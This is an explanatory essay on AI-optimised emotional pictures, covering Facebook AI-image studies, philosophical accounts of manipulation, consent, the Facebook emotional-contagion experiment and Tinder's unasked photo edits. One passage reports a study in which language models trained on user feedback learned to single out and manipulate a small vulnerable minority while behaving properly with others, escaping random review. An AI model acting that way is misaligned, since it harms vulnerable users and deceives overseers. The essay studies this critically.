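Such an experiment would need many people. Suppose 5% of viewers donate after seeing the original picture and 6% after seeing the edited one. Researchers would need about 8,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. We would learn very little from a study of a few hundred people that found no effect, even though using the edited picture in a campaign that reached a million people would bring in 10,000 more donors.

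### Emotional AI pictures on Facebook

Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples of emotional AI pictures come from Facebook. *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a study of such pictures and the comments below them, though the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests.

*The illusion of reality* analyses comments on Facebook pictures and includes no experiment. Miskolczi collected 146 pictures from 12 public pages between March and May 2025. Each picture had to show at least two kinds of visible fault, such as distorted fingers or unreadable lettering, and an online detector had to rate it at least 60% likely to be AI-generated. Miskolczi then removed comments that seemed to come from automated accounts, about a fifth of the total, and analysed the remaining 8,922.

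About half of the pictures appealed to nostalgia, with scenes such as elderly couples celebrating an anniversary or families on old-fashioned farms. Roughly another quarter invited compassion for someone, such as a child whose parent had died. Others showed people with remarkable handicrafts or people whose birthday nobody had remembered.

Most of the comments were friendly. Birthday wishes made up 22%, encouragement 20% and religious messages 17%. Miskolczi counted 520 comments as sceptical or critical, which is 5.8% of the total, although the paper prints 5.28%. But 84 of these only questioned how somebody had made the object in the picture. That leaves 436 comments, or 4.9%, from people who seem to have realised that the picture was fake.

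The other 95% were not necessarily fooled. People who spot a fake may scroll on without commenting, and someone who writes "Happy birthday!" may not have thought about whether the person exists. The sample also excluded AI pictures without visible faults, which might have fooled more people.

The claims about cognitive biases are even weaker, because Miskolczi inferred the biases from the wording of comments. For example, the paper treats a comment admiring a couple's 60 years together as evidence of *anchoring*, in which a first impression distracts people from later details, but people would write the same thing under a real photograph.

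The captions may also have prompted much of the engagement. One picture of a doctor came with a complaint that nobody had wished the doctor a happy birthday, which gave viewers an obvious reply. To find out what the picture added, researchers would need to post the same caption with a real photograph, a less emotional picture or no picture. Setionago does acknowledge that the study cannot show whether the pictures changed anyone's views or behaviour, which is its most important limit.

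Such pictures can reach a huge audience. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, studied 120 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Together, the images received hundreds of millions of engagements and exposures. One post, with 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, was among the 20 most viewed pieces of content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

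That post showed a kitchen. At least 43 of the pages posted pictures of houses or cabins, compared with 25 that posted pictures of children and ten that posted pictures of Jesus, so strong emotion is not necessary for success. Strangeness may help too. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, received 209,000 engagements with the caption "Made it with my own hands!"

Some of the pages used this attention to send people to a website full of advertisements, through a link in the first comment. Others offered products that didn't exist or tried to get personal details from people who commented. The engagement figures don't show how many people followed the links or lost money. They may also be inflated, because some pages appeared to have fake followers.

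### Who chose the pictures?

Miskolczi writes that AI-generated images are "visually optimized to trigger strong emotional responses" and that their themes appear optimised for engagement. But the study looked only at finished posts and their comments, so it provides no evidence about how anyone chose or made the pictures, including whether software optimised them.

People and Facebook's ranking system seem to have done most of the selecting. DiResta and Goldstein found pages that reused one another's captions and even identical images, as one would expect if operators copied whatever had worked. Facebook then decided who saw the posts. Recommended posts from pages people didn't follow rose from 8% of feed views in 2021 to 24% in late 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the ranking system promoted AI images because people were likely to engage with them, but they couldn't test this from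 outside the company.

If they are right, a learned predictor helped distribute the pictures, but it only chose between finished posts and did not tell an editor how to change them. Changes to distribution can have a large effect. Russell (2026), in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, reports that when LinkedIn added a button for reporting low-quality AI content, more than a million people used it in the first month, and the content's reach fell by 40%.

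Selection by real viewers has one advantage over a search guided by a predictor, which may give a very high score to a picture that moves nobody. A picture that has drawn a million genuine reactions has already affected people. Page operators can post hundreds of pictures that cost little to make, see which ones succeed and make more like them, without training a network or knowing why a picture worked.

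Content mills now apply the same approach to political themes. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, reports that they are producing thousands of patriotic AI videos about the US war against Iran. The videos may influence how viewers see the war even if their makers only want to make money, but their popularity alone can't show that they do.

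None of these accounts of Facebook documents a campaign that used a predictor's scores to generate or edit pictures until they became more persuasive. The JD.com experiment comes closest. It used a predictor to train a generator and showed the generated pictures to millions of people, but its aim was to sell products.

A political campaign that tried to copy it would have trouble getting enough data. A shop learns within seconds whether someone clicked, but no platform can record whether someone changed their mind. The campaign could train a predictor on donations instead, but these are much rarer than clicks. If one showing in 1,000 led to a donation, about 95% of pictures shown 50 times would receive none, and the predictor would have almost nothing to learn from. The campaign would probably have to train on clicks, and would then get pictures that attract clicks, whether or not they persuade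 anyone.

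## When optimising for a reaction counts as manipulation

A picture can change what people do without manipulating them. If a shopper clicks on a kettle because the picture shows it clearly, they have no grounds for complaint. Someone who buys an alarm because an edited picture made a safe street look dangerous does have grounds, even if the evidence that such pictures change most people's behaviour is weak. Philosophers disagree about what the complaint is, so they reach different verdicts on the same picture.

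### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives openly. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but they understand this and can explain afterwards why they acted. Manipulated people don't fully understand why they acted.

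Suppose someone who loves martinis ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them openly, so Susser and colleagues don't call it manipulation. Other friends post true articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will probably see them, and keep their plan secret. These friends are manipulating the person, even if the person agrees that drinking less is the better choice.

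Susser and colleagues give three marks of a manipulative practice: it is hidden, it exploits weaknesses (including emotional ones) in how people make decisions, and it targets particular people. Only the first is strictly necessary, and it must be intentional. Targeting makes the influence more effective and so more worrying.

People rarely know everything that affects their decisions, but Susser and colleagues consider an influence open, rather than hidden, if people's ordinary assumptions about it are correct. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials put it there to discourage smoking through fear and disgust. If alcohol companies had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the same picture would be manipulative. AI researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example,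 defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. A belief should be true and relevant to the matter at hand. A desire should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. An emotion should fit the situation, and should draw attention to something only as far as it matters. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about losing her job, and her partner Jack reminds her of this during an argument about whose family to visit for the holidays. Her worry may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to that decision.

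For Noggle, whether an attempt to influence someone is manipulative depends on what the person making the attempt thinks the other should believe, want or feel. Lying is similar, since someone who sincerely asserts something false is mistaken but not lying.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden or meant to mislead. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, picks a method of bringing it about, and doesn't care whether the method shows the person any reasons they may have for it. Klenk calls this careless influence. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. (In applying this test to a meditation app, the paper accidentally reverses the answers, treating "no" as the sign of manipulation.)

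One of Klenk's examples is Zaire, a marketing expert who starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why companies are targeting her, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to be hidden, Zaire's expertise would mean she wasn't being manipulated. Klenk adds that defining manipulation as hidden encourages governments to train the public to spot it instead of restraining the people who do it.

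### Five cases

A film studio uses a fear predictor to choose the poster for a horror film. A charity takes a true photograph of a hungry child and adjusts the light and colour to maximise its sadness score, without changing what the photograph shows. A company that sells home alarms tunes an advert to frighten people in a district with little crime. A user lingers on pictures of wasps because of a phobia, so a social media feed shows that user more of them. A phone app makes pictures calmer at its user's request.

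The verdicts in the table come from applying the three definitions to these cases.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror poster | No | No, if the film is frightening | Yes, if any picture that sold tickets would do |
| Charity photograph | Only if donors would not expect the editing | Only if the charity wants more sadness than it thinks fitting | Yes, if any picture that raised money would do |
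| Alarm advert | Unclear | Yes, if the company knows that crime is low | Yes |
| Wasp feed | Unclear, because nobody may have meant to hide anything | No, if nobody intended the fear | Yes |
| Calming filter | No | No | Yes, on a literal reading |

Most people would probably call the alarm advert manipulative, but it is a difficult case for the hidden-influence account. Viewers know that an alarm company wants to sell alarms and that frightening pictures help, so a viewer who buys an alarm could be like the martini drinker, who gives in to an open temptation. Susser and colleagues could reply that viewers assume an advert for their own district reflects some local risk, and that the company exploits this assumption. This is a good reply if viewers do assume it, which researchers could find out by asking them.

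On Noggle's account, a company that knows crime is low is manipulating viewers with the advert, but a sales manager who sincerely believes that burglars are everywhere is not. Noggle accepts a similar conclusion about a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, and argues that we should condemn this person for racism instead. But the viewer sees the same advert and feels the same unnecessary fear whatever the manager believes. Noggle's definition therefore works better as a rule for people who make pictures than as a way for viewers to tell whether they are being manipulated.

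Whether the charity photograph is manipulative depends heavily on the goal given to the software. Noggle says it is not manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that someone gives their suffering its proper weight. But "proper weight" implies a certain amount of sadness, while the charity's software maximises predicted sadness. A charity that followed Noggle would decide how much sadness the situation deserves and set that as the target score, which several of the newer editors allow.

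Klenk's account has the opposite problem of covering too much. Muting the colours of a picture gives the user no reason to feel calm, so the maker of the filter seems to meet both of Klenk's conditions even though the user asked for the effect. Klenk acknowledges that the account makes many ordinary sales manipulative and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but a definition that counts both the filter and the alarm advert as manipulative can't explain why only one of them seems objectionable. Noggle's comparison with therapy fits the filter better. In that comparison, a psychologist who uses conditioning to give patients desires that match their own beliefs is treating them rather than manipulating them.

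The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) suggests that perhaps we should presume manipulation is wrong but drop that presumption in certain settings, such as drama that plays on the audience's emotions. This exception might cover the horror poster. The fear it causes also gives people a sample of what the film offers, which helps them decide whether to buy a ticket.

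Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on a definition. They examine four features:

- *Incentives*: influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect its objective.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
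- *Harm*: people would have been better off without the influence.

The wasp feed may well have all four. The calming filter is not covert, and Carroll and colleagues think people can meaningfully agree to this kind of influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

They also suggest that influence is persuasion if people are aware of it and agree to it, and coercion if they are aware of it but don't agree. But a commuter who hates horror films and sees the horror poster at a bus stop is aware of the influence and hasn't agreed to it, yet nobody is forcing them to do anything.

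Harm is hard to judge because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without the edited photograph, the donor might have spent the money on something less worthwhile. The user of the feed might otherwise have seen fewer wasps on that platform but more on another. Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing the comparison already involves judging which changes in people are acceptable.

There may be no definition of manipulation that fits every case. According to the Stanford entry, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is a cluster of features, none of them essential. The entry also describes Anne Barnhill's more practical suggestion of identifying the feature that makes people suspect manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem.

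### The argument against optimising for a reaction

For optimised pictures, the suspicious feature is that software chooses them for their effect on viewers. The argument against this practice has three premises:

1. The software selects pictures for the reaction they are likely to cause.
2. A strong reaction is no guide to whether the feeling fits the facts.
3. Viewers cannot see the selection.

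Therefore, the argument goes, optimised pictures tend to bypass viewers' judgement.

The best objection to the premise about selection is that software can select for other things besides the viewer's reaction. Existing systems already keep pictures realistic, close to the original or suited to a product, and an alarm company could similarly require the predicted fear to match the local burglary rate. The practice could therefore be harmless, but this doesn't show that it usually is, because the existing limits don't measure whether a feeling is warranted.

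The premise about feelings and facts does not always hold, because emotions often help people judge a situation. Noggle, following the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, says that emotions draw attention to what matters, as when fear makes someone notice an approaching tornado. If dangerous streets usually look more frightening than safe ones, fear of a street is evidence that it is dangerous.

But this evidence disappears when someone optimises the pictures. Suppose 10% of a city's streets are dangerous. Ordinary photographs frighten a viewer in 80% of cases when the street is dangerous and 20% when it is safe. If a photograph frightens the viewer, the probability that the street is dangerous is

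(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

which is about three times the probability for a street chosen at random. Now suppose an editor makes every photograph frightening. Both percentages become 100, and the probability falls to 0.10. The viewer's fear feels the same as before but no longer says anything about the street. The premise therefore holds for pictures that software has optimised without regard to the facts, which are the ones the argument is about.

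Critics of the premise about hidden selection usually reply that advertisers have always tested pictures, and that everyone knows it. A viewer who recognises an advert can discount the fear and return from 0.31 to 0.10. The Stanford entry cites Robert Arrington, who argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people. The reply is strong for a poster but weaker for a feed, where an optimised picture may appear between a friend's holiday photographs and a news story. Zaire's example suggests that even viewers who know about the selection may fail to discount the feeling.

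The conclusion also needs more careful wording. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, hardly any influence bypasses judgement completely. If "bypassing judgement" covers every influence other than rational argument, it includes dressing up for a job interview and showing drivers the results of texting at the wheel. If appeals to emotion can be rational, we still have to work out which ones are.

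Massimo Renzo, whose work the entry discusses, offers a better description. On his account, manipulators use people's ability to reason to interfere with their attempts to respond to reasons. The homeowner who feels afraid, infers that the district is dangerous and buys an alarm has reasoned sensibly, but from bad evidence, because the company's picture produced the fear.

With this change, the argument is strong when viewers treat a feeling as information about the world, as with the alarm advert, but weak when they want the feeling itself, as with the horror poster and the calming filter.

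### What automation, scale and personal tailoring add

A studio that shows two posters to a test audience is also selecting for a reaction, but when software does the selecting, a person may never look at the picture and ask whether it is fair. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of website tools that test two designs on visitors and automatically install the winner. The owner may only want more sales, but the winning design may trick visitors in a way the owner never chose or noticed.

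In the Stanford entry's example, a passenger on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a job rival out of the door to make them late for the interview. The entry uses this example against an argument by some defenders of *nudges* (small changes in how choices are presented), who say that choosing a presentation deliberately isn't manipulative because people must present choices in some way. One could similarly defend optimising a picture by arguing that every picture causes some reaction, and the same answer would apply.

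Pictures are harder to check when there are many versions. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that companies that personalise their marketing may produce too many versions to monitor, or to recover later. Viewers also find it harder to compare what they have seen. If an alarm company puts one frightening poster all over a district, residents can discuss it and someone can compare it with the crime figures. That is harder when 5,000 households each get a different picture, because nobody knows what the neighbours saw.

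Software that tailors a picture to one person can use that person's weaknesses. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Susser and colleagues consider it clearly manipulative to aim adverts at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools to target people in this way.

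Software can also learn to single out vulnerable people without being told to. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

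Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who examines the feeds of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users. The experiment involved text and simulated people, so it doesn't show that a feed of pictures would behave the same way. The experiment with evolved animal pictures didn't test how much their effect depended on the individual viewer. Personal tailoring is not yet a proven way to frighten people with pictures, but it is a good reason to check what happens to the most vulnerable users.

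### Manipulation and deception

Deceiving people means trying to make them believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Noggle, Susser et al., and Carroll et al. all treat deception as one kind of manipulation, so people can be manipulated without being deceived.

An accurate picture can be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane and mentions some real, recent crashes. Similarly, suppose burglars broke into one of the district's 5,000 homes last year, and the alarm company shows every household an unedited photograph of the broken door. The photograph is accurate, but viewers may feel as though burglaries are common. By Noggle's standards, the company is drawing far more attention to the burglary than it deserves.

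A made-up picture need not manipulate or deceive anyone. The monster on a horror poster doesn't exist, and viewers know this. A charity might use a generated picture of a hungry child to protect the privacy of real children. If the charity says the picture is generated, and the sadness it causes fits the situation the charity describes, the picture neither deceives donors nor manipulates them.

The two can also occur together, as with the broken streetlamp added to a campaign's picture of a street.

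*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception and a lack of transparency together because it holds that both always circumvent rational decision-making. But removing one may leave the other. Viewers who see a notice that a picture is AI-generated learn that the scene may not be real, but not that software chose this version out of ten thousand because it was the most frightening. Disclosing the selection would help more, though Klenk points out that disclaimers only address manipulation that depends on being hidden.

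### Who is responsible when nobody intended the effect?

The engineers set the feed to maximise viewing time, and pictures of wasps increased it. Perhaps nobody at the company knows that the user is afraid of wasps. The Stanford entry sets out several ways to classify such a case. We could say that manipulation doesn't require intent. We could say that it does, in which case the feed isn't manipulating anyone, or that software manipulates only in a looser sense. We could follow Klenk and count any influence that shows no concern for people's reasons as manipulation. Or we could call the feed manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent such effects.

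The last option is the most useful for assigning responsibility, because designers can change what they build. It also has support from Marcia Baron, quoted in the entry, who argues that a person can manipulate by aiming to get someone to do something and being reckless about the method.

Carroll and colleagues describe a method that can help to locate the source of the problem. It uses a diagram of what affects what, in which a system has an incentive to influence people if a path from its choices to its reward passes through them. For the wasp feed, the path is

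picture → user's fear → viewing time → reward

so the feed has an incentive to frighten the user. For an editor guided by a predictor, the path is only

edit → predictor's score

and no viewer appears on it, because the score is the same whether or not anyone ever looks at the picture. In this technical sense, the editor has no incentive to influence anyone, even if a company built it to frighten people. The company has the incentive, and it can't blame the software for finding an unexpected route to its goal, because the fear *was* the goal.

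An incentive doesn't guarantee that a system acts on it, so Carroll and colleagues also consider intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly uses intent to separate systematic manipulation from chance. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a more exact test, drawn from work by Ward and colleagues. Under this test, a system was trying to cause an outcome if another course of action would have worked just as well for the system had the outcome been guaranteed to happen anyway.

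Suppose the user would be equally frightened whatever the feed showed. If landscapes would then hold the user's attention as well as wasps do, the feed was using wasps to cause fear. If wasps would still work better, perhaps because they are brightly coloured, the fear was a side effect. Nobody can run this experiment, but the company could check whether people without the phobia also linger on wasps. If they don't, fear is probably why the user does.

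Finding this kind of intent in software doesn't excuse the people behind it. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, even as the systems become harder to predict.

Manipulation may involve a team that trains the predictor, a company that builds it into an editor, an advertiser that orders the pictures, and a platform that decides who sees them. Whoever chose the objective and could check the results should bear the most responsibility. A team that publishes a fear predictor has less control over how it is used, and the same predictor could help a therapist choose pictures for a patient. An advertiser that asks only for clicks has chosen the objective, but may depend on the platform to learn how the pictures got those clicks.

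The company also becomes more responsible as it learns what the feed is doing. In the first week, it might reasonably say that it didn't know the feed was using someone's phobia. Once the user has complained, or the company's own tests have revealed the pattern, the company is choosing to leave the feed unchanged. Even Noggle's definition may then apply, because the company is knowingly keeping up a fear that it has no reason to think is warranted. It can't avoid responsibility by never running the tests, since a business that rewards software for holding people's attention should expect some of that attention to come from fear.

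## Consent of viewers and of the people in the pictures

Someone who buys a ticket for a horror film has agreed to be frightened, unlike a user whose feed keeps showing wasps. The consent of people other than viewers matters too. An optimised picture may show a real person's face, and the predictor that scored it was trained on the reactions of people who rated pictures, lingered over them or wore a sensor.

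### What viewers need to know

Viewers validly consent to seeing an optimised image only if they know what reaction its maker wants to cause, can refuse without giving up something important, and can stop looking at any time.

| Viewer | Knows the aim? | Can refuse? | Can stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phobia patient | Yes, from the therapist | Yes, if other treatment is available | Yes, if the therapist agrees to a signal |
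| Horror audience | Yes, from the poster | Yes | Yes, by leaving |
| User of a calming filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, by turning it off |
| Someone scrolling a feed | Usually not | Only by giving up the feed | Only by giving up the feed |

Viewers can know the aim without knowing every detail. A horror audience agrees to be frightened, within some rough limits, but would get less from the film if it knew exactly when the monster would appear.

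Limits matter more for the phobia patient. A search for the most frightening picture, like the one that used people's fear ratings to evolve pictures of animals, produces a picture that neither patient nor therapist can describe beforehand. The patient can't sensibly agree to that picture, but can agree to a limit on how frightening it may be, such as 6 out of 10.

Gebhardt and colleagues set similar conditions for their calming editors. Users themselves should switch on the editing, it should serve their own goals, and the maker should be open about it. Even then, users may not realise what they have agreed to. Someone who asks for calmer pictures probably expects the editor to soften colours, not to remove a person from a photograph.

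### Do terms of service count as consent?

A platform might reply that people agreed to its methods when they signed up. The best-known dispute about this reply concerns an experiment on Facebook. It led the journal PNAS to publish a warning, Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), about a paper it had accepted on the experiment.

Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, tested whether emotions spread through a social network. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. One experiment hid posts with positive words and the other hid posts with negative words. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the person loaded the feed, depending on their user ID. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

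| Posts hidden | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

*Change in percentage points of all words written, from Kramer, Guillory and Hancock. The effect size, d, is in standard deviations.*

These effects are tiny. People wrote about 40 words per post, so a fall of 0.10 percentage points means one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. The smallest effect size is probably a misprint, because a test statistic of 2.71 with about 310,000 people gives

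d ≈ 2 × 2.71 / √310,000 ≈ 0.01

and the same calculation reproduces the other three values. The experiment also measured what people wrote, not what they felt. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact.

The paper stated that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the project didn't fall under its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* names the lack of consent beyond the terms of service and the lack of proper outside ethical review as the two main causes of the outcry that followed.

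Kramer defended the study by saying that the team wanted to investigate a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and was concerned that gloomy posts might keep people away from Facebook, as The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014) reported. The company added that it hadn't linked the data to specific accounts. This addresses privacy complaints, but people can object to an attempt to change their mood even if they aren't identified.

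Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. US rules for research on people treat both as best practice in most cases, but those rules didn't bind Facebook, which is a private company.

The terms of service don't meet the conditions for valid consent. Users couldn't learn from them what Facebook was trying to find out that week, could refuse only by leaving Facebook, and couldn't ask to stop something they didn't know about. The hidden posts were still on friends' own pages, but users had no reason to look for them there.

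Users can guess that a feed tries to show them what they will find interesting, so by using it they accept that aim. They had no reason to guess that Facebook was hiding their friends' good news to see how their mood changed. Facebook could reply that it filters every feed, because people's friends post more than anyone can read, and that if hiding a post requires consent, so does every change to the ranking. But that reply ignores the difference between an aim users can guess and one they can't. Puschmann and Bozdag, in *All the world's a laboratory?*, see a problem with the filtering itself, and ask how far people can trust what they read when the criteria are largely opaque.

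The tiny effect makes the experiment less harmful, but it doesn't make up for the lack of consent, because Facebook learned how small the effect was only by running the experiment. Some people may also have been affected much more than the average. An average change of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed by 0.02, or that one person in 50 changed by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. With about 155,000 people in each group, one in 50 is 3,100 people.

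### Does telling viewers weaken the effect?

People who know that software has edited a picture to calm or frighten them may discount the feeling or resent the edit. Gebhardt and colleagues designed their edits to be subtle partly because people resist and find ways around tools that feel coercive, such as time limits. But they didn't test whether telling viewers about an edit changes its effect.

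Their greyscale pictures lowered arousal even though anyone can see that a photograph has lost its colours, which suggests that an edit can work without being hidden. This is only partial evidence, because viewers may not have guessed why the colour was removed. Horror films give another reason to expect some effect to survive when viewers know the purpose, since people still jump when they know exactly how the director is trying to scare them.

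A proper test of whether telling viewers about an edit weakens its effect would need four groups. Two would see the original pictures and two the edited ones, and one group in each pair would be told about the editing. Suppose an edit changes viewers' feelings by 0.4 standard deviations when they don't know about it, and by half that when they do. With the usual 5% significance threshold, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 785 people per group, or more than 3,100 in all. None of the editing studies was nearly that large.

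Telling viewers about the edit may or may not remove its effect, but either result would weaken the case for keeping it secret. If the effect survives, a company has no good reason to hide the edit. If the effect disappears, the edit worked only on people who didn't know about it, and the company can hardly claim that they had agreed to it.

The exception is when people agree in advance not to know. Volunteers in a drug trial accept that they won't learn whether they are taking the drug or a placebo until the trial ends. Similarly, users of a calming filter could agree to let it alter some pictures without marking them, provided they can see the originals later.

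### The people in the pictures

Gebhardt and colleagues obtained consent from the people who browsed the study's feeds. The photographs came from a collection of more than ten million Instagram posts by 33,935 influencers, and the paper does not mention consent from anyone pictured. The diffusion editor aged people, covered them up, made a woman posing in black jeans less attractive, and changed the expressions of a bride and groom. When given the opposite target, it made people look better.

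If every viewer knew about these edits and had agreed to them, the viewers would have no complaint, but the bride would still appear on strangers' screens with an expression she didn't have at her wedding. Her complaint is that someone used her face to produce a feeling in other people, and altered it because her real expression produced the wrong feeling. The editor would have needed to ask her permission as well as notify viewers.

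A picture can also mislead viewers without wronging the person in it. CBS News' *In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI* (2026) covers men who improve their own dating photographs, one of whom calls the result "very subtle". These men have agreed to the edits, so if anyone has grounds for complaint, it is the people they date.

Sometimes a picture wrongs both the viewer and the person in it. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Dupré, 2026) describes accounts on X that alter real photographs of celebrities to attract attention, apparently for a share of the platform's revenue. On 2 November 2026, one account posted pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus edited to look unhealthily thin, and blamed a divorce. A week later, it posted pictures in which she looked several sizes larger. These were photographs of the actress Lena Dunham with Cyrus's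 face added, so the account had used two women's bodies without asking either. A label saying "edited with AI" would protect viewers from a false belief about Cyrus's health, but strangers could still discuss her altered body.

A filter that runs on one viewer's phone is harder to judge because nobody else sees the result. It resembles drawing a moustache on a magazine cover, which few people would call a serious wrong to the person pictured. Gebhardt and colleagues add that influencers already use beauty filters to make their pictures more stirring, so a calming filter gives some control back to viewers. This is a reasonable reply to the influencer who posted the picture, but a weaker one to a friend in the background, who chose neither the post nor the filter.

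Pictures of people the viewer knows need more care. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest that a filter could detect friends and family and leave pictures of them unchanged, because personal meaning strongly affects how people react to a picture. Also, if a filter gives a friend's tearful face a neutral expression, the viewer may not call to ask what is wrong.

### Photographs that platforms changed unasked

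*From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon* (Foley, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, users of all three platforms complained of software generating or editing photographs without their consent. On Tinder, a dating app, the edits changed users' own profile photographs.

Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos* describes, in the first person, waking up to find a profile photograph with waxy skin and a swollen eyelid. Below it was a button marked "Enhanced", already switched on. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues* quotes another user, Jeni Rubin, as saying "Those are not my teeth" about a change Rubin discovered on logging in after a month away.

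Tinder's replies are only partly convincing. According to its help page *Photo Enhance*, the tool makes pictures clearer and better lit and is "not designed to" change facial features or skin tone, and an automatic check confirms that the result still looks like the user. This describes what Tinder intended, but the new teeth suggest that the check can fail.

The page also tells users they can compare the two versions and return to the original at any time. But the tool edits eligible photographs automatically, so users can refuse only after the change, and other people may see the new face first. The page holds users "ultimately responsible" for what they upload, which seems unfair when the tool has changed the face they uploaded.

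Tinder also said that in its own tests more than 90% of users who got an enhanced picture kept it, and fewer than 0.5% flagged it as inaccurate. Keeping a picture is weak evidence of consent when the company has already switched the enhancement on. Unless Tinder counted only people who had looked at the new version, someone like Rubin would have counted for a month as a user who kept the picture. The company says the tool affected few people and that it has paused the rollout. Global Dating Insights expects the tool to return, perhaps with a different way of opting in.

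Nothing in Tinder's description suggests that a predictor of viewers' reactions guided these edits. The case is still evidence of how people respond when software changes their faces without being asked to, and they would have stronger grounds for complaint if an editor altered their faces to win more matches.

A person who asks for one edit has not consented to others. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes getting an "improved" face along with the dog. She laughed it off at first, then began to see herself differently. A flattering edit can therefore hurt the person in the picture, perhaps because it shows which parts of a face the software treats as faults.

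Making a photograph public doesn't mean agreeing to have it edited. In July 2026, Meta launched a feature that let people generate images of someone by tagging their public Instagram account. The feature applied only to adults, and users could control whether others could use their public pictures. Meta still withdrew it within days, admitting it had "missed the mark".

### The people whose reactions are measured

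Ratings, bodily signals and viewing time reveal different things about a person's fears. A rating is the most direct measure, and people know when they are giving one. They have much less control over how much they sweat or how long they pause while scrolling.

Sweating reveals less than one might expect, since it proved a poor guide to fear in the search for frightening animals.

Viewing time is ambiguous too, but platforms can collect a great deal of it. Suppose 5% of users are afraid of wasps and linger on 60% of wasp pictures, while everyone else lingers on 20%. One long look raises the probability that a user is afraid from 5% to about 14%. If the looks are independent, five in a row raise it to

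(0.05 × 0.6⁵) / (0.05 × 0.6⁵ + 0.95 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.93

The real figure would be lower, because the looks aren't fully independent. An entomologist, for example, lingers on every wasp out of interest. Even so, a platform could make a good guess about a fear the user has never mentioned to anyone.

People who agree to one use of their reactions have not agreed to every other use. The volunteers who rated spider pictures were helping to develop a treatment for phobias. Although the average scores reveal very little about any one volunteer, a volunteer might reasonably object if somebody used the same ratings to make frightening advertisements. Withdrawing would be difficult by then, because removing one person's influence from a trained network usually means retraining it.

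A patient's record is more sensitive because it describes one person and works best on that person. A therapist can use pictures the patient rated 3, 4 and 5 out of 10 to plan the next session, but an advertiser could use the same pictures to choose how much to frighten the patient. The patient agreed to the measurements for therapy, so any other use needs new consent.

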